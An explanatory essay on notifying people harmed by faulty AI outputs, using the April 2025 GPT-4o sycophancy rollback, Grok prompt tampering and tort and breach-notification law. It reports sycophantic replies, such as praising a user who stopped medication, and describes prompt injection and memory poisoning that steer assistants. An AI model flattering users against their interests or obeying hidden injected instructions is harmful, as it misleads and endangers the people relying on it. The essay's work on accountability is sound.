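# Notifying people harmed by a deployed AI model's outputs

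## What it means to notify someone about a model's output

AI companies sometimes discover that a model they released gave bad answers for a while, for example because a training change skewed its advice or an outsider found a way to steer it. Repairing the model fixes only its future answers. People who received the earlier ones may still be relying on them, and it is not yet settled whether the company should notify them individually. Other industries have dealt with similar problems for longer. Carmakers write to the owners of cars with faulty brakes, and laboratories call the doctor when a blood result turns out to be wrong.

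An example from AI is OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, complaints and its own monitoring had convinced the company that there was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation) to reduce the worst of the sycophancy. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that free users had the old version again and that paying users would follow "hopefully later today", as Fortune reported. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first full public explanation, puts ChatGPT's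 audience at 500 million people a week. Neither OpenAI post gives the number of people who used the faulty version.

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI wrote that the update led ChatGPT not only to flatter users but also to validate doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions, and acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Users posted screenshots of such replies. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a joke business idea as genius and suggesting that its owner invest $30,000 in it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists of US federal agencies, recounts the reply to a user who claimed to have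 stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Some of these users were testing the model (VentureBeat mentions one who was pretending to have paranoid delusions), so the screenshots are good evidence of what the update could produce, but not of how many people got such replies in earnest.

Even the dates of the problem are not clear-cut. In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) found that the late-March version OpenAI went back to was one of the updates Altman had publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. A letter to everyone who used ChatGPT between 24 and 29 April would therefore have covered the acute episode but left out people who encountered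 milder sycophancy before or after it.

### What OpenAI told its users

On 25 April OpenAI announced the update in its *Model Release Notes*, a running web page of changes, saying it would make GPT-4o feel "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks". In the 29 April entry, the company said it had reverted the update because of overly agreeable responses. In the first blog post, published the same day, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable", conceded that sycophantic conversations can cause distress, and pointed users to settings for adjusting ChatGPT's manner. Staff also posted on X, and the head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, took questions on Reddit. The longer post followed on 2 May.

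That second post is candid by industry standards. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service goes down. The comparison is apt, but most users need nothing further from a postmortem once the service is back up. Someone who had asked ChatGPT that weekend whether to quit a job or stop taking a prescription drug could have used a suggestion to think it over again, and neither post contains one. OpenAI did admit to "communication errors", meaning that it had not announced the update properly and that its release notes had been too sparse. It promised to explain future changes and their known limitations, but made no promise about contacting people after a change had gone wrong.

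There is no mention of a message to individual users in either post, the release notes, VentureBeat's report at the time, or the later investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Georgetown Law's July brief lists as its last open question how OpenAI informed users, after the rollback, about the kind of responses they had been getting. US state attorneys general later sent a letter demanding direct notice, and the Iowa Attorney General hosts a copy.

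### Why the fix leaves old answers in place

ChatGPT is a hosted model, meaning that it runs on OpenAI's computers and the user's phone or browser only sends and receives messages. OpenAI explained that to update the model, its engineers start from a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes replies, which reward signals score, and the engineers adjust it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In April they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes were harmless individually but together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The automated test results looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was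 slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

Because all ChatGPT users share the same central copy of a model, one decision can change it for everyone within a day or so, for better or worse. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o without users doing anything, whereas a carmaker has to get each car back to a garage for repair. But the replacement only affects later answers. Those from the last week of April remained in saved chats, emails and business plans, and in what people had come to believe about themselves. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model, according to OpenAI's release notes, so a single chat may contain a bad answer from one model followed by sound ones from its successor. ChatGPT also keeps a memory of past conversations, and OpenAI saw cases in which that memory made the sycophancy worse, though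 it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Outside the chat window, a model's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse, as Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. They also mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court penalised two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Improving ChatGPT does not correct a brief that has already been filed.

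The lawyers in that case were affected users, people who received faulty outputs. Their client, who had perhaps never used ChatGPT, would count as an affected third party, someone harmed by the output of a model they did not use. Anyone planning notifications has to decide what to do about both groups.

It also has to settle who notifies people, because the company that knows about a fault is often not the one that has the customers. A developer trains and releases a model, and a deployer uses it in its own product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, which makes April 2025 an easy case in this respect. Many other products use a developer's model through an API, which lets one company's software call on another's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries recount that in 2020 the companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends. If that model had developed a fault,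 OpenAI would have been best placed to spot the cause, and Replika to know which users had been given bad advice. A deployer can also go on using a version that the developer has already taken out of its own chatbot. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025, Willison (2025) noted that the API still offered the old models.

### Wrong, manipulated and compromised outputs

From here on, "output fault" means a defect that made a model's outputs wrong, manipulated or compromised for an identifiable period or group of users. The definition requires an identifiable period or group because language models make errors all the time, and nobody could send a letter about each one. One study that Popchanovska and colleagues cite found that an earlier generation of general-purpose models invented material in 58% to 88% of their answers to checkable questions about US federal court cases.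 A fault with a start date or a list of affected accounts is more manageable.

Outputs count as wrong here when the company's own mistake has degraded them and no attacker is involved. In one small case, on 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. It restored the setting on 4 February. OpenAI's release notes give both dates but no estimate of how many answers were worse. The GPT-4o update also belongs here, though it fits less neatly because much flattery contains no false statement to correct.

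Outputs are manipulated when an outsider steers the model through material it reads or remembers. Microsoft (2026) described companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, so that a click would tell the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found 50 such attempts from 31 companies, several of them aimed at health or financial advice. Success varied by assistant, but where an attempt worked, the user might get slanted recommendations for weeks without any sign that something was wrong.

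An output is compromised when someone has altered the system itself without authority. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up "white genocide" in its replies on the social network X for a few hours. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, whoever made the change had got round its review process. Like OpenAI, xAI explained this in a public post. xAI could say roughly when its fault began, which is useful for notification. In a case like Microsoft's, where users click on doctored links around the web, the company may have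 no single starting point to work from.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) maintains an official vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. The OECD's summary of it lists poisoning and prompt injection among the main classes.

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The person who types it usually wants the result, so there is little to tell them. If anyone needs to hear, it is the people against whom they used the output.
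- Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which change what it does for its user. Here the user is the victim, and often has no idea.
- Poisoning is tampering with training data, stored memory or reference documents so that a model gives the outputs an attacker wants. Poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model; a poisoned memory affects one account. The buttons that Microsoft found used injection as the way in and left a poisoned memory behind.

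### Individual notice and the messages that resemble it

Individual notice is a message telling a particular person that outputs they received, or outputs about them, were faulty. Companies send several other kinds of message that can be mistaken for it.

The most common notice is a standing warning, such as ChatGPT's small-print "ChatGPT can make mistakes". This warning applied equally on 23 April and 26 April, so users could not learn from it that anything had changed. It also seems to have done little to lower people's trust. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These people got into serious trouble while the warning was on display, but the reporting does not tie their cases to the four-day update, and a count of such cases cannot show how many other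 users the warning made careful.

Public notice is a blog post, status page or press statement addressed to everyone and to no one in particular. Everything that OpenAI is known to have published about the GPT-4o update falls under this heading. Public notice has a real advantage, which is that it can reach people whom the company has no means of identifying, third parties among them. Its weakness is that the reader has to come across it and then work out that it applies to them. Someone who follows AI news on X would have managed both within hours. A person whom ChatGPT had persuaded that they were a divine messenger seems a less likely reader of OpenAI's blog. (One user reported that the model began insisting on this after an hour's conversation, according to Georgetown Law, though not that they believed it.)

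A regulator report goes to a public authority and may lead to an investigation, but filing one does not notify the people affected, who may never learn that it exists. The rules for such reports are unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between how incidents are defined, monitored and reported, and offers a reporting template as a starting point for bringing the different frameworks together.

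There is no good count of how often companies notify individuals after an AI fault. Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the responses reported in 6,893 incident entries into 32 categories, including incident reporting, risk disclosure, product restrictions, compensation and denial. None of the categories is specifically about telling the people affected. This is at most weak evidence that such notices are rare, because the researchers used one news article per entry, and journalists can easily miss a private message to a customer. Some notices may also fall under a broader category, such as "user rights and recourse".

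Among the proposals, Georgetown Law (2025) separates these messages most clearly, in a list of remedies for sycophancy published that November. It asks companies to keep a public log of incidents and, as a separate item, to notify users directly if they were exposed to harmful sycophantic outputs, with specific examples. It also asks companies how many users they have ever notified this way. For the April update, such a message might have gone to each account that had used GPT-4o between the rollout and the rollback. It might have given the dates, described the kind of reply that was at fault, and suggested a second look at any advice about health, money or other people.

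## Deciding whether a fault calls for individual notice

Most output faults are too minor to notify anyone about, but a few are serious enough that failing to notify people would be hard to defend. US product law is a good starting point for telling them apart, because US courts have long had to decide when a manufacturer must warn people about a danger it discovered after the sale.

### The test for a warning after sale

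The best-known version of the test is section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, from 1998. A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and it has no force in a state until the courts there adopt it. Under section 10, a seller who fails to warn after a sale is liable for the resulting harm to persons or property if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would give one when all of these conditions hold:

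1. The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk that the product will injure someone or damage their property.
2. The seller can identify the people who might need a warning, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The drafters meant the duty to warn after a sale to be narrow. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes two of them, the law professors Henderson and Twerski, calling post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". They joked that flashing the words on a screen would make industry representatives "turn ashen white".

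The conditions can defeat a sympathetic claim. John Lewis lost four fingers in 1988 to a snow blower that the Ariens Company had made in 1966. Studies had described the danger in 1971 and 1975, but Lewis bought the machine later, second-hand, in 1982. In *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but ruled for Ariens, because a manufacturer could not be expected to find someone in Lewis's position. A lower court in the same case had suggested that a manufacturer might have to reach second-hand owners through the internet and the press if a danger were urgent and threatened very many people. This is the argument for public notice when individual notice is impossible. Iowa's highest court has also adopted section 10, but a federal appeals court concluded that Nebraska would impose no such duty.

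The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also noted that the duty concerns substantial risks, not improvements in safety. Under this test, a company that releases a more accurate model has no reason to write to everyone who used the old one.

### Applying the conditions to model outputs

Section 10 applies only to harm to "persons or property". It could cover an injury from a wrong dose, but not money lost on a bad investment tip or a friendship damaged by a flattering reply. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that courts should extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Unless they do, section 10 is more useful to an AI company as a guide to good judgement than as a prediction of its liability.

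The knowledge condition can give a company a reason not to search its logs after a fault, since the search may produce the knowledge that obliges it to act. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The phrase "should know" offers some protection against wilful ignorance, but a court can apply it only if someone outside the company has reason to suspect a fault.

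Identifying people is easier for a chatbot company with user accounts than it was for Ariens. It is less clear that those people are unaware of the risk, since most people have heard that chatbots make mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people notice a chatbot's mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently wrong chatbot 21% of the time and a consistently right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the right one 38%. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and a pharmacist would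 presumably catch a wrong dose more often than these participants caught wrong physics. Still, someone who asks about a rash or a tenancy agreement seldom learns the right answer soon afterwards, so a company can reasonably assume that most recipients of a faulty answer have not spotted it.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that a company has done enough by warning users in advance. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that took the user's side, with or without a banner above the chat. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. One saying that it might validate users "even when you are wrong" made people trust the chatbot a little less, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or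 more willing to repair the relationship.

For a warning to be worth sending, people must also be able to act on it. The best evidence that they can is an experiment in which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points with a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed and by 11.9 points with the standard version. The researchers then told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its specific false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 and 15.4 points respectively, ending lower than before the experiment. However, the correction came straight after the deception and took the form of a whole conversation, so an email three weeks later would probably do less.

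The format of a correction may matter less than expected. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with 120 people in which a friendly chatbot made a false health claim, which was then corrected by a web page, an "expert" chatbot or the original chatbot. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally. Participants rated the original chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert. This offers some reassurance to a company afraid that admitting a fault will drive users away, although a single friendly correction about spinach or sleep is very different from a letter about a dangerous dose.

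The remaining condition requires weighing the risk against the burden of notice. Sending an email costs almost nothing. The larger burdens are working out who should get it, taking up recipients' time, and worrying people who were never at risk.

### Why a company might owe a notice

Section 10 describes when a seller is liable, but not why silence would be wrong. One answer is that people should correct what they have told others once they learn it was false. The law has a limited version of this duty. Under section 551(2)(c) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), someone in a business transaction who learns that their earlier statement was untrue or misleading must take reasonable care to tell the other party. In *United States Nat. Bank of Oregon v. Fought* (1981), the Oregon Supreme Court traced the idea to an 1880 opinion by the British judge Lord Blackburn, who wrote that a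 person who discovers such an error "can no longer honestly keep up that silence".

Applying this to AI depends on three assumptions, each open to question: that the company made a statement to the user, that it now knows the statement was false, and that the user may still be relying on it.

- Nobody at the company wrote the answer or believed it. But the company sells or promotes the model as a source of answers, and a bank could hardly disown a wrong balance on the ground that a computer had printed it. For moral purposes that seems close enough to a statement.
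- After a fault, the company often knows only that a batch of answers contains more bad ones than usual, not which ones are bad. It can honestly say that much, so the duty shrinks to fit what it knows.
- The older wording that the Oregon court quoted made an exception for a listener who had already acted on the statement. This is sensible for a sale, where the correction would come too late to save the bargain. It makes little sense for medicine, because the person who has already taken the wrong dose needs the correction most.

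The legal duty is narrower than the moral one. In *Fought*, accountants knew that a client's president was diverting money he had promised to deposit for a bank, but they said nothing, and the bank lost over $100,000. The Oregon Supreme Court held that section 551 gave the bank no claim because the accountants were not party to a transaction with it, though the court sent the case back for a finding on whether they had meant to mislead the bank. A person harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot would face the same difficulty. Citing a 1995 US appeals court ruling on securities law, *Duty to correct vs duty to update*, from Inquirer Business, distinguishes a company's duty to correct a statement that was wrong when made from a duty to update a forecast that later events overtook. Similarly, advice that matched medical guidance in March is not an output fault merely because the guidance changed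 in June.

A separate argument, based on danger rather than speech, is that a company that has created a danger should tell the people at risk what it knows about it if they cannot find out themselves. Before *Lewis*, Massachusetts courts had accepted a similar rule, which required a manufacturer that learned of a risk created by its own negligence to take reasonable steps to warn at least the purchaser. According to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, New Jersey's highest court took a similar view of knowledge that a manufacturer acquires later. The premise that people cannot find out themselves is very strong for AI, because a user sees one conversation and cannot tell that thousands of others went wrong in the same way. The premise that the company created the danger holds best for its own training mistakes. In an attack, an outsider did the damage, but the company keeps some responsibility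 because it chose to let its model read and obey material from strangers.

The broadest argument for notice rests on respect for a person's own decisions. Someone who relied on corrupted advice should have the chance to decide again, even if the decision turned out well. This explains what is offensive about manipulation, where an attacker has replaced the user's purposes with his own and the company knows it. But the argument would also require notice of every model adjustment that changes advice. Companies adjust their models constantly, every adjustment changes some advice, and hardly anyone wants to hear about all of them. The argument therefore has to be limited to faults that the person would see as a real reason to reconsider.

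Company law's materiality test can be used to decide whether a fault calls for individual notice. In *van den Wildenberg v. Sign-Zone Holdings, L.P.* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court considered an investor who had turned down an investment after seeing three forecasts of the company's 2023 earnings, from $10.1 million to $22.5 million. He later discovered that the company had another forecast, of $20.7 million. The court held that this omission was not material, since the figure lay within the range he had seen and would not have significantly altered the "total mix" of information. For a chatbot, the test is whether news of the fault would significantly change how much weight a reasonable person gives the answer. News that a model was unusually eager to agree would matter a great deal to someone it had encouraged to stop taking medication, but very little to someone whose limerick it had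 praised. The test therefore gives even vague harms such as flattery a threshold, which is rough but similar to the one courts already apply to business forecasts.

### A rule with invented numbers

A company still needs a way to compare thousands of people at modest risk with a handful at grave risk. One simple rule is to notify when

*p × r × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the fault materially affected the recipient, *r* is the chance that a notice changes what an affected recipient does, *L* is the loss that this change averts, and *c* is the cost of notifying one person. All the figures below are invented, to show how the rule works.

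Suppose a model gave wrong advice about the dose of a drug, 2% of recipients were materially affected, 30% of those would act on a notice, and acting would avert a loss of $5,000. The expected benefit of a notice is then 0.02 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $30 per recipient. If each notice costs $1, the company should send it. If the model instead flattered users about their poems, with a 2% chance of a material effect, a 10% chance that a notice would change a decision, and a loss of $20, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.1 × $20 = $0.04 per recipient, so the company should not send a notice.

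In the dosage example, the company does not need to know precisely how bad the harm is. With *p*, *r* and *c* unchanged, the loss could fall to about $167 before the notice stopped being worthwhile. But if the company cannot tell who asked about the drug and has to write to its whole user base, *p* drops from 2% to 0.02%, the benefit falls to 30 cents, and the same fault no longer justifies writing to everyone. The people at risk are in as much danger as before, so the right response is usually to spend more on finding them, or to put out a prominent public notice, before concluding that nothing can be done.

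The $1 cost is almost entirely the reader's time and attention, so the objection about too many notices should be counted here. If people come to ignore notices, each trivial one lowers *r* for the next serious one, and the sender should include that loss in *c*. The objection is a good reason to send few notices, but it doesn't justify sending none. The Delaware court made a related point in a footnote, citing earlier authority that companies need not bury shareholders in unreliable or speculative information.

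The company also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the values used in the calculation. A notice would embarrass the company, while users bear most of the loss if it stays silent. A slightly pessimistic estimate of *r* can release the company from a duty to notify users and save it the expense. Recording the estimates and the reasons for them in a form that an outsider can later inspect would at least make convenient guesses visible.

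Some people will reject the calculation altogether. Suppose that hidden instructions led an assistant to recommend a slightly more expensive insurance policy, costing each user $6 a year. Under the rule, the company would not tell them. Many of those users would be angry to learn that the company knew somebody had tampered with their advice and decided that they were not worth a dollar. They would have a point, because the $6 doesn't measure the wrong done by the tampering and the concealment. Relying on averages also makes a person badly harmed by a rare fault less likely to be notified than someone equally harmed by a common one.

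However, the company can respect people's right to know without emailing them. It could label the affected conversations in users' histories or provide a page where people can check their own accounts. Either would be much less intrusive than messaging everyone, and would leave emails and alerts for cases where the benefits of interrupting people outweigh the drawbacks. A sensible default is to give people access to the facts whenever the fault was material and the company can identify who was affected, and to interrupt those people when the stakes are high. If someone deliberately manipulated the output, there is a case for interrupting the people affected even when the stakes are fairly low.

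### Hard cases

**An ordinary error that cost one user money.** A model misreads a currency in a contract and the user loses $800. This is not an output fault, because it isn't tied to a particular period or group of users, and the company normally doesn't know it happened. A user who complains may deserve a refund but doesn't need a notice, because they already know about the error. The objection that models err constantly holds in cases like this one. It fails if the complaint leads engineers to discover that the model has misread that currency for everyone since the last update. It also fails in the rare case where an employee reviewing a conversation sees that the model has told somebody to mix bleach and ammonia. Messaging that person is justified even without a general policy on model errors.

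**A systematic error about one drug.** For nine days after an update, a model sometimes states a dose of a common painkiller that is double the maximum. This is the clearest case for individual notice. The company made the error, users cannot see the pattern, the harm is physical, and recipients can act on the notice, for example by calling a doctor or throwing away a note of the wrong dose. The main doubt is whether to notify people who asked about the drug during those days and got the right dose. Given the numbers above, the company should write to them too, since a needless check takes only a couple of minutes.

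**A jailbreak by the user.** A user who deliberately defeats the safety rules knows what they did, so no argument for notice applies to them. But someone else may be reading the model's answers. In the conspiracy experiment, the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards, and participants who had no part in that were misled. (Removing the safeguards was hardly necessary, since the standard version attempted to persuade people of the conspiracy in 97% of conversations.) Visitors to a fraudulent website with a doctored chatbot would be in the same position, and they have a strong claim to a warning if the developer can identify them.

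In a hidden prompt injection, an assistant reads a web page containing text the user never sees and then steers the user towards one supplier. The user almost certainly doesn't know, since the attack works only if they don't. The misleading advice may not seem suspect either. Costello and colleagues found that people rated the strength of arguments for a conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for arguments debunking one, and trusted AI more afterwards than before. The form of the notice should depend on the stakes. A label on the conversation is enough if the injection affected a choice of headphones, but the company should contact the user at once if it affected a choice of cancer clinic or caused the assistant to send private files to a stranger.

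**A poisoned reference source.** Someone alters a page of guidance that an insurer's assistant consults before answering questions about claims. Only answers that drew on that page are suspect, so the list of recipients may be short and *p* close to 1 for each of them. Notifying them then takes little effort and is worthwhile even if individual losses are modest. If the attacker instead poisons the assistant's memory of a particular user, the company has another reason to write. Unless it can clean the memory itself, the bad advice will continue until the user deletes the false entry.

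### A week of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the hardest case and, since the GPT-4o update, the best known. It seldom involves a false statement to retract. How much a week of it harms people's judgement is partly an empirical question, and researchers now have good experiments on it.

The most prominent study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of its three experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, which replied eight times. Compared with the other participants, those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes,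 and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The results for real conflicts are the more reliable guide here. After a single conversation, the two groups differed by about one point on being in the right and half a point on willingness to make amends, both on seven-point scales. The researchers measured intentions straight afterwards, so the results don't show whether anyone failed to apologise as a result.

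Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreeable answers can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose that someone has seen some evidence *d*₀ and settled on a favourite hypothesis *h\**. On seeing a new example *d*₁, they should update their belief in any hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

*p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)*

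A user who repeatedly updates on examples from the real world moves towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, *h\**. The user grows more confident in *h\** because they take these examples for independent evidence, when the examples depend only on what they already believed. Averaged over everyone who might start from the same evidence, beliefs end up distributed exactly as they began, so the extra confidence reflects no progress towards the truth.

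To test this, the researchers asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will think the guess is right, while 2, 8, 14 would have exposed the mistake. Of the people who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the default GPT-5.1 and 8.4% of those who used a version told to confirm users' guesses. Both versions also inflated people's confidence. The task took about five minutes and nobody had anything at stake, but the result supports the argument from respect for people's decisions, because users can reason properly and still be misled.

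It also makes a notice harder to draft. The ordinary model did no better than the one told to confirm. Similarly, the sycophantic model in the experiment on real conflicts endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. These experiments compare sycophancy with impartiality, and none measured the effect of going from a fairly sycophantic model to a very sycophantic one, which is the change users experience in a bad week.

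The closest evidence on repeated exposure comes from a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers found no significant effect on intellectual humility or time spent with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more. This is a little hard to reconcile with the results on apologies, though people can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more.

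Together these results suggest a small average effect on most users, though the effect on a few could still be large. They also give a low estimate of *r*, since the banner about sycophancy hardly changed people's judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that their banners may have failed because a general warning does not feel personally relevant. A notice about a particular conversation would be more personal and so might work better, but they did not test one.

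Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for a typical user *p* is 2%, *r* is 5% and *L* is $20. A notice is then worth 2 cents. Sending it to all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have averted $10 million in losses at a cost of $500 million, mostly in readers' time. For someone who had discussed stopping a prescribed drug that week, *p* might be 5% and *L* $20,000. With *r* still 5%, the notice is worth $50. On these numbers, it would be better to post a public notice for everyone and send individual messages to people who had asked about medication, self-harm, large sums of money or leaving a partner. The company would have to search private conversations for their most sensitive subjects to find those people, and some users might mind that more than the flattery.

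## Checking data-breach and cybersecurity law

A statute may already require a company to notify people, in which case the company may not have to decide whether to do so. Data-breach laws are a natural place to start, since AI companies already send individual notices under them. These laws protect data but don't cover the quality of advice, so a chatbot can give a million people the wrong dose of a painkiller without breaking any of them. However, a glitch that shows one user another user's chat can start a legal deadline the same day.

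### Breach notification under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places the duty to notify on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. OpenAI is the controller for people who use ChatGPT directly. When a business builds a developer's model into its own service, the business is usually the controller and the developer is usually the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The controller works through four steps.

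1. It decides whether a personal data breach has happened. Article 4 defines this as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Accidents count, so no hacker is necessary.
2. It establishes when it became aware. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, that is the point at which it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A processor that discovers a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.
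3. Under Article 33, it reports the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can supply details in stages, and it must keep an internal record even of breaches it doesn't report.
4. Under Article 34, if the breach is likely to create a *high* risk for people, it tells them too, "without undue delay". The message must explain in plain language what happened, what the consequences may be, what the company is doing about it and whom to contact.

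Whether a risk is high depends on how bad the consequences could be and how likely they are. Under the Board's guidelines, companies should consider how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people in it, and whether those people are vulnerable. A leaked conversation about an abortion or a debt, with a name attached, would almost certainly be high risk, while a leaked list of newsletter subscribers rarely would be.

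Article 34 has three exceptions. The company need not write to people if the data was unreadable to outsiders, for example through encryption, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it may use a public communication instead, but this must inform people "in an equally effective manner". A company blog post that few affected people will read probably doesn't meet that standard. Because the company must still give notice even when the effort would be disproportionate, this exception is stricter than the cost-benefit rule in the previous section. The authority can also overrule a company that has decided the risk isn't high and order it to notify people.

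The EU has not yet changed these rules, but it is considering amendments in the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Under the proposed wording, which LexBlog (2025) compares with the current text, companies would report a breach to the authority only if it was likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* adds that there would be a common reporting template. The EU's data protection authorities supported the new threshold and deadline in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states settled their position on 21 October 2026. They must now negotiate with the Parliament.

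These proposals concern reports to authorities and would not change the threshold for telling individuals, but they could still affect individuals indirectly. Companies now report many breaches that they consider moderate, and the authority can disagree with that rating. Under the proposals, companies would report only the breaches they rate as high-risk, so the authority would have fewer chances to order a company to notify people when it had decided not to.

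### Deadlines in the United States

Every US state has its own breach law. Most apply only to listed kinds of information, typically a name combined with data such as a Social Security number, a bank account number and its access code, or medical details. This is much narrower than the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person, so a state law might not cover a leaked chat about a failing marriage.

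State laws tend to be more precise than the GDPR about timing. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify individuals within 30 days of discovering a breach. New York adopted a 30-day limit in December 2024, and Texas allows 60 days. Other states set no number of days and require notice without unreasonable delay. California also lets a company use a substitute for ordinary notice in certain cases, for instance when ordinary notice would cost more than $250,000 or when more than 500,000 people are affected. The company must then email everyone whose email address it has, post a prominent notice on its website, and notify statewide media.

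The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires health providers, insurers and their contractors to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. They must also tell the media if the breach involves more than 500 residents of one state. An improper disclosure counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. HIPAA would apply to a hospital's own chatbot that mixed up two patients' records, but generally not to a person who describes their symptoms to ChatGPT at home. A separate Federal Trade Commission rule covers breaches at some health apps outside HIPAA.

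### When a faulty answer is also a data breach

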